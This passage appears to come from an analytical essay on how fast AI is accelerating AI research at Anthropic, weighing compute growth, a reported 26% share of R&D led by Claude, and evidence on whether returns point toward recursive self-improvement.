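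Compute for experiments probably did grow. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips. Tadepalli models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so tripling labour alone would raise the pace 1.8-fold, while tripling both would raise it threefold. Tadepalli calculates that if Anthropic expanded its research compute in proportion, AI's share of the acceleration would be below half instead of 80%. In that case, freezing the supply of chips would slow progress more than METR's figure suggests.

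Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

A 26% share is too small to explain a large productivity gain on its own. If Claude's part took no human time and people did the other 74% at the same speed as before, they would finish the work only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). A tenfold gain would have to come mostly from AI assistance with work that people still lead, or from extra work that nobody would otherwise have done. The measure is more useful for showing how close Anthropic is to the point where Eth and Davidson's model starts, with AI doing all the research. Progress before that point also uses up some of the easy improvements,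 which would leave fewer for fully automated research to find.

Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would keep progress from accelerating further. This mildly supports the view that r is above 1, but the models assume fixed hardware, and Anthropic's was growing. To measure r on fixed hardware, a company would have to hold its research compute constant for some months while AI took over more of the work, and then report whether its software improved faster or slower.
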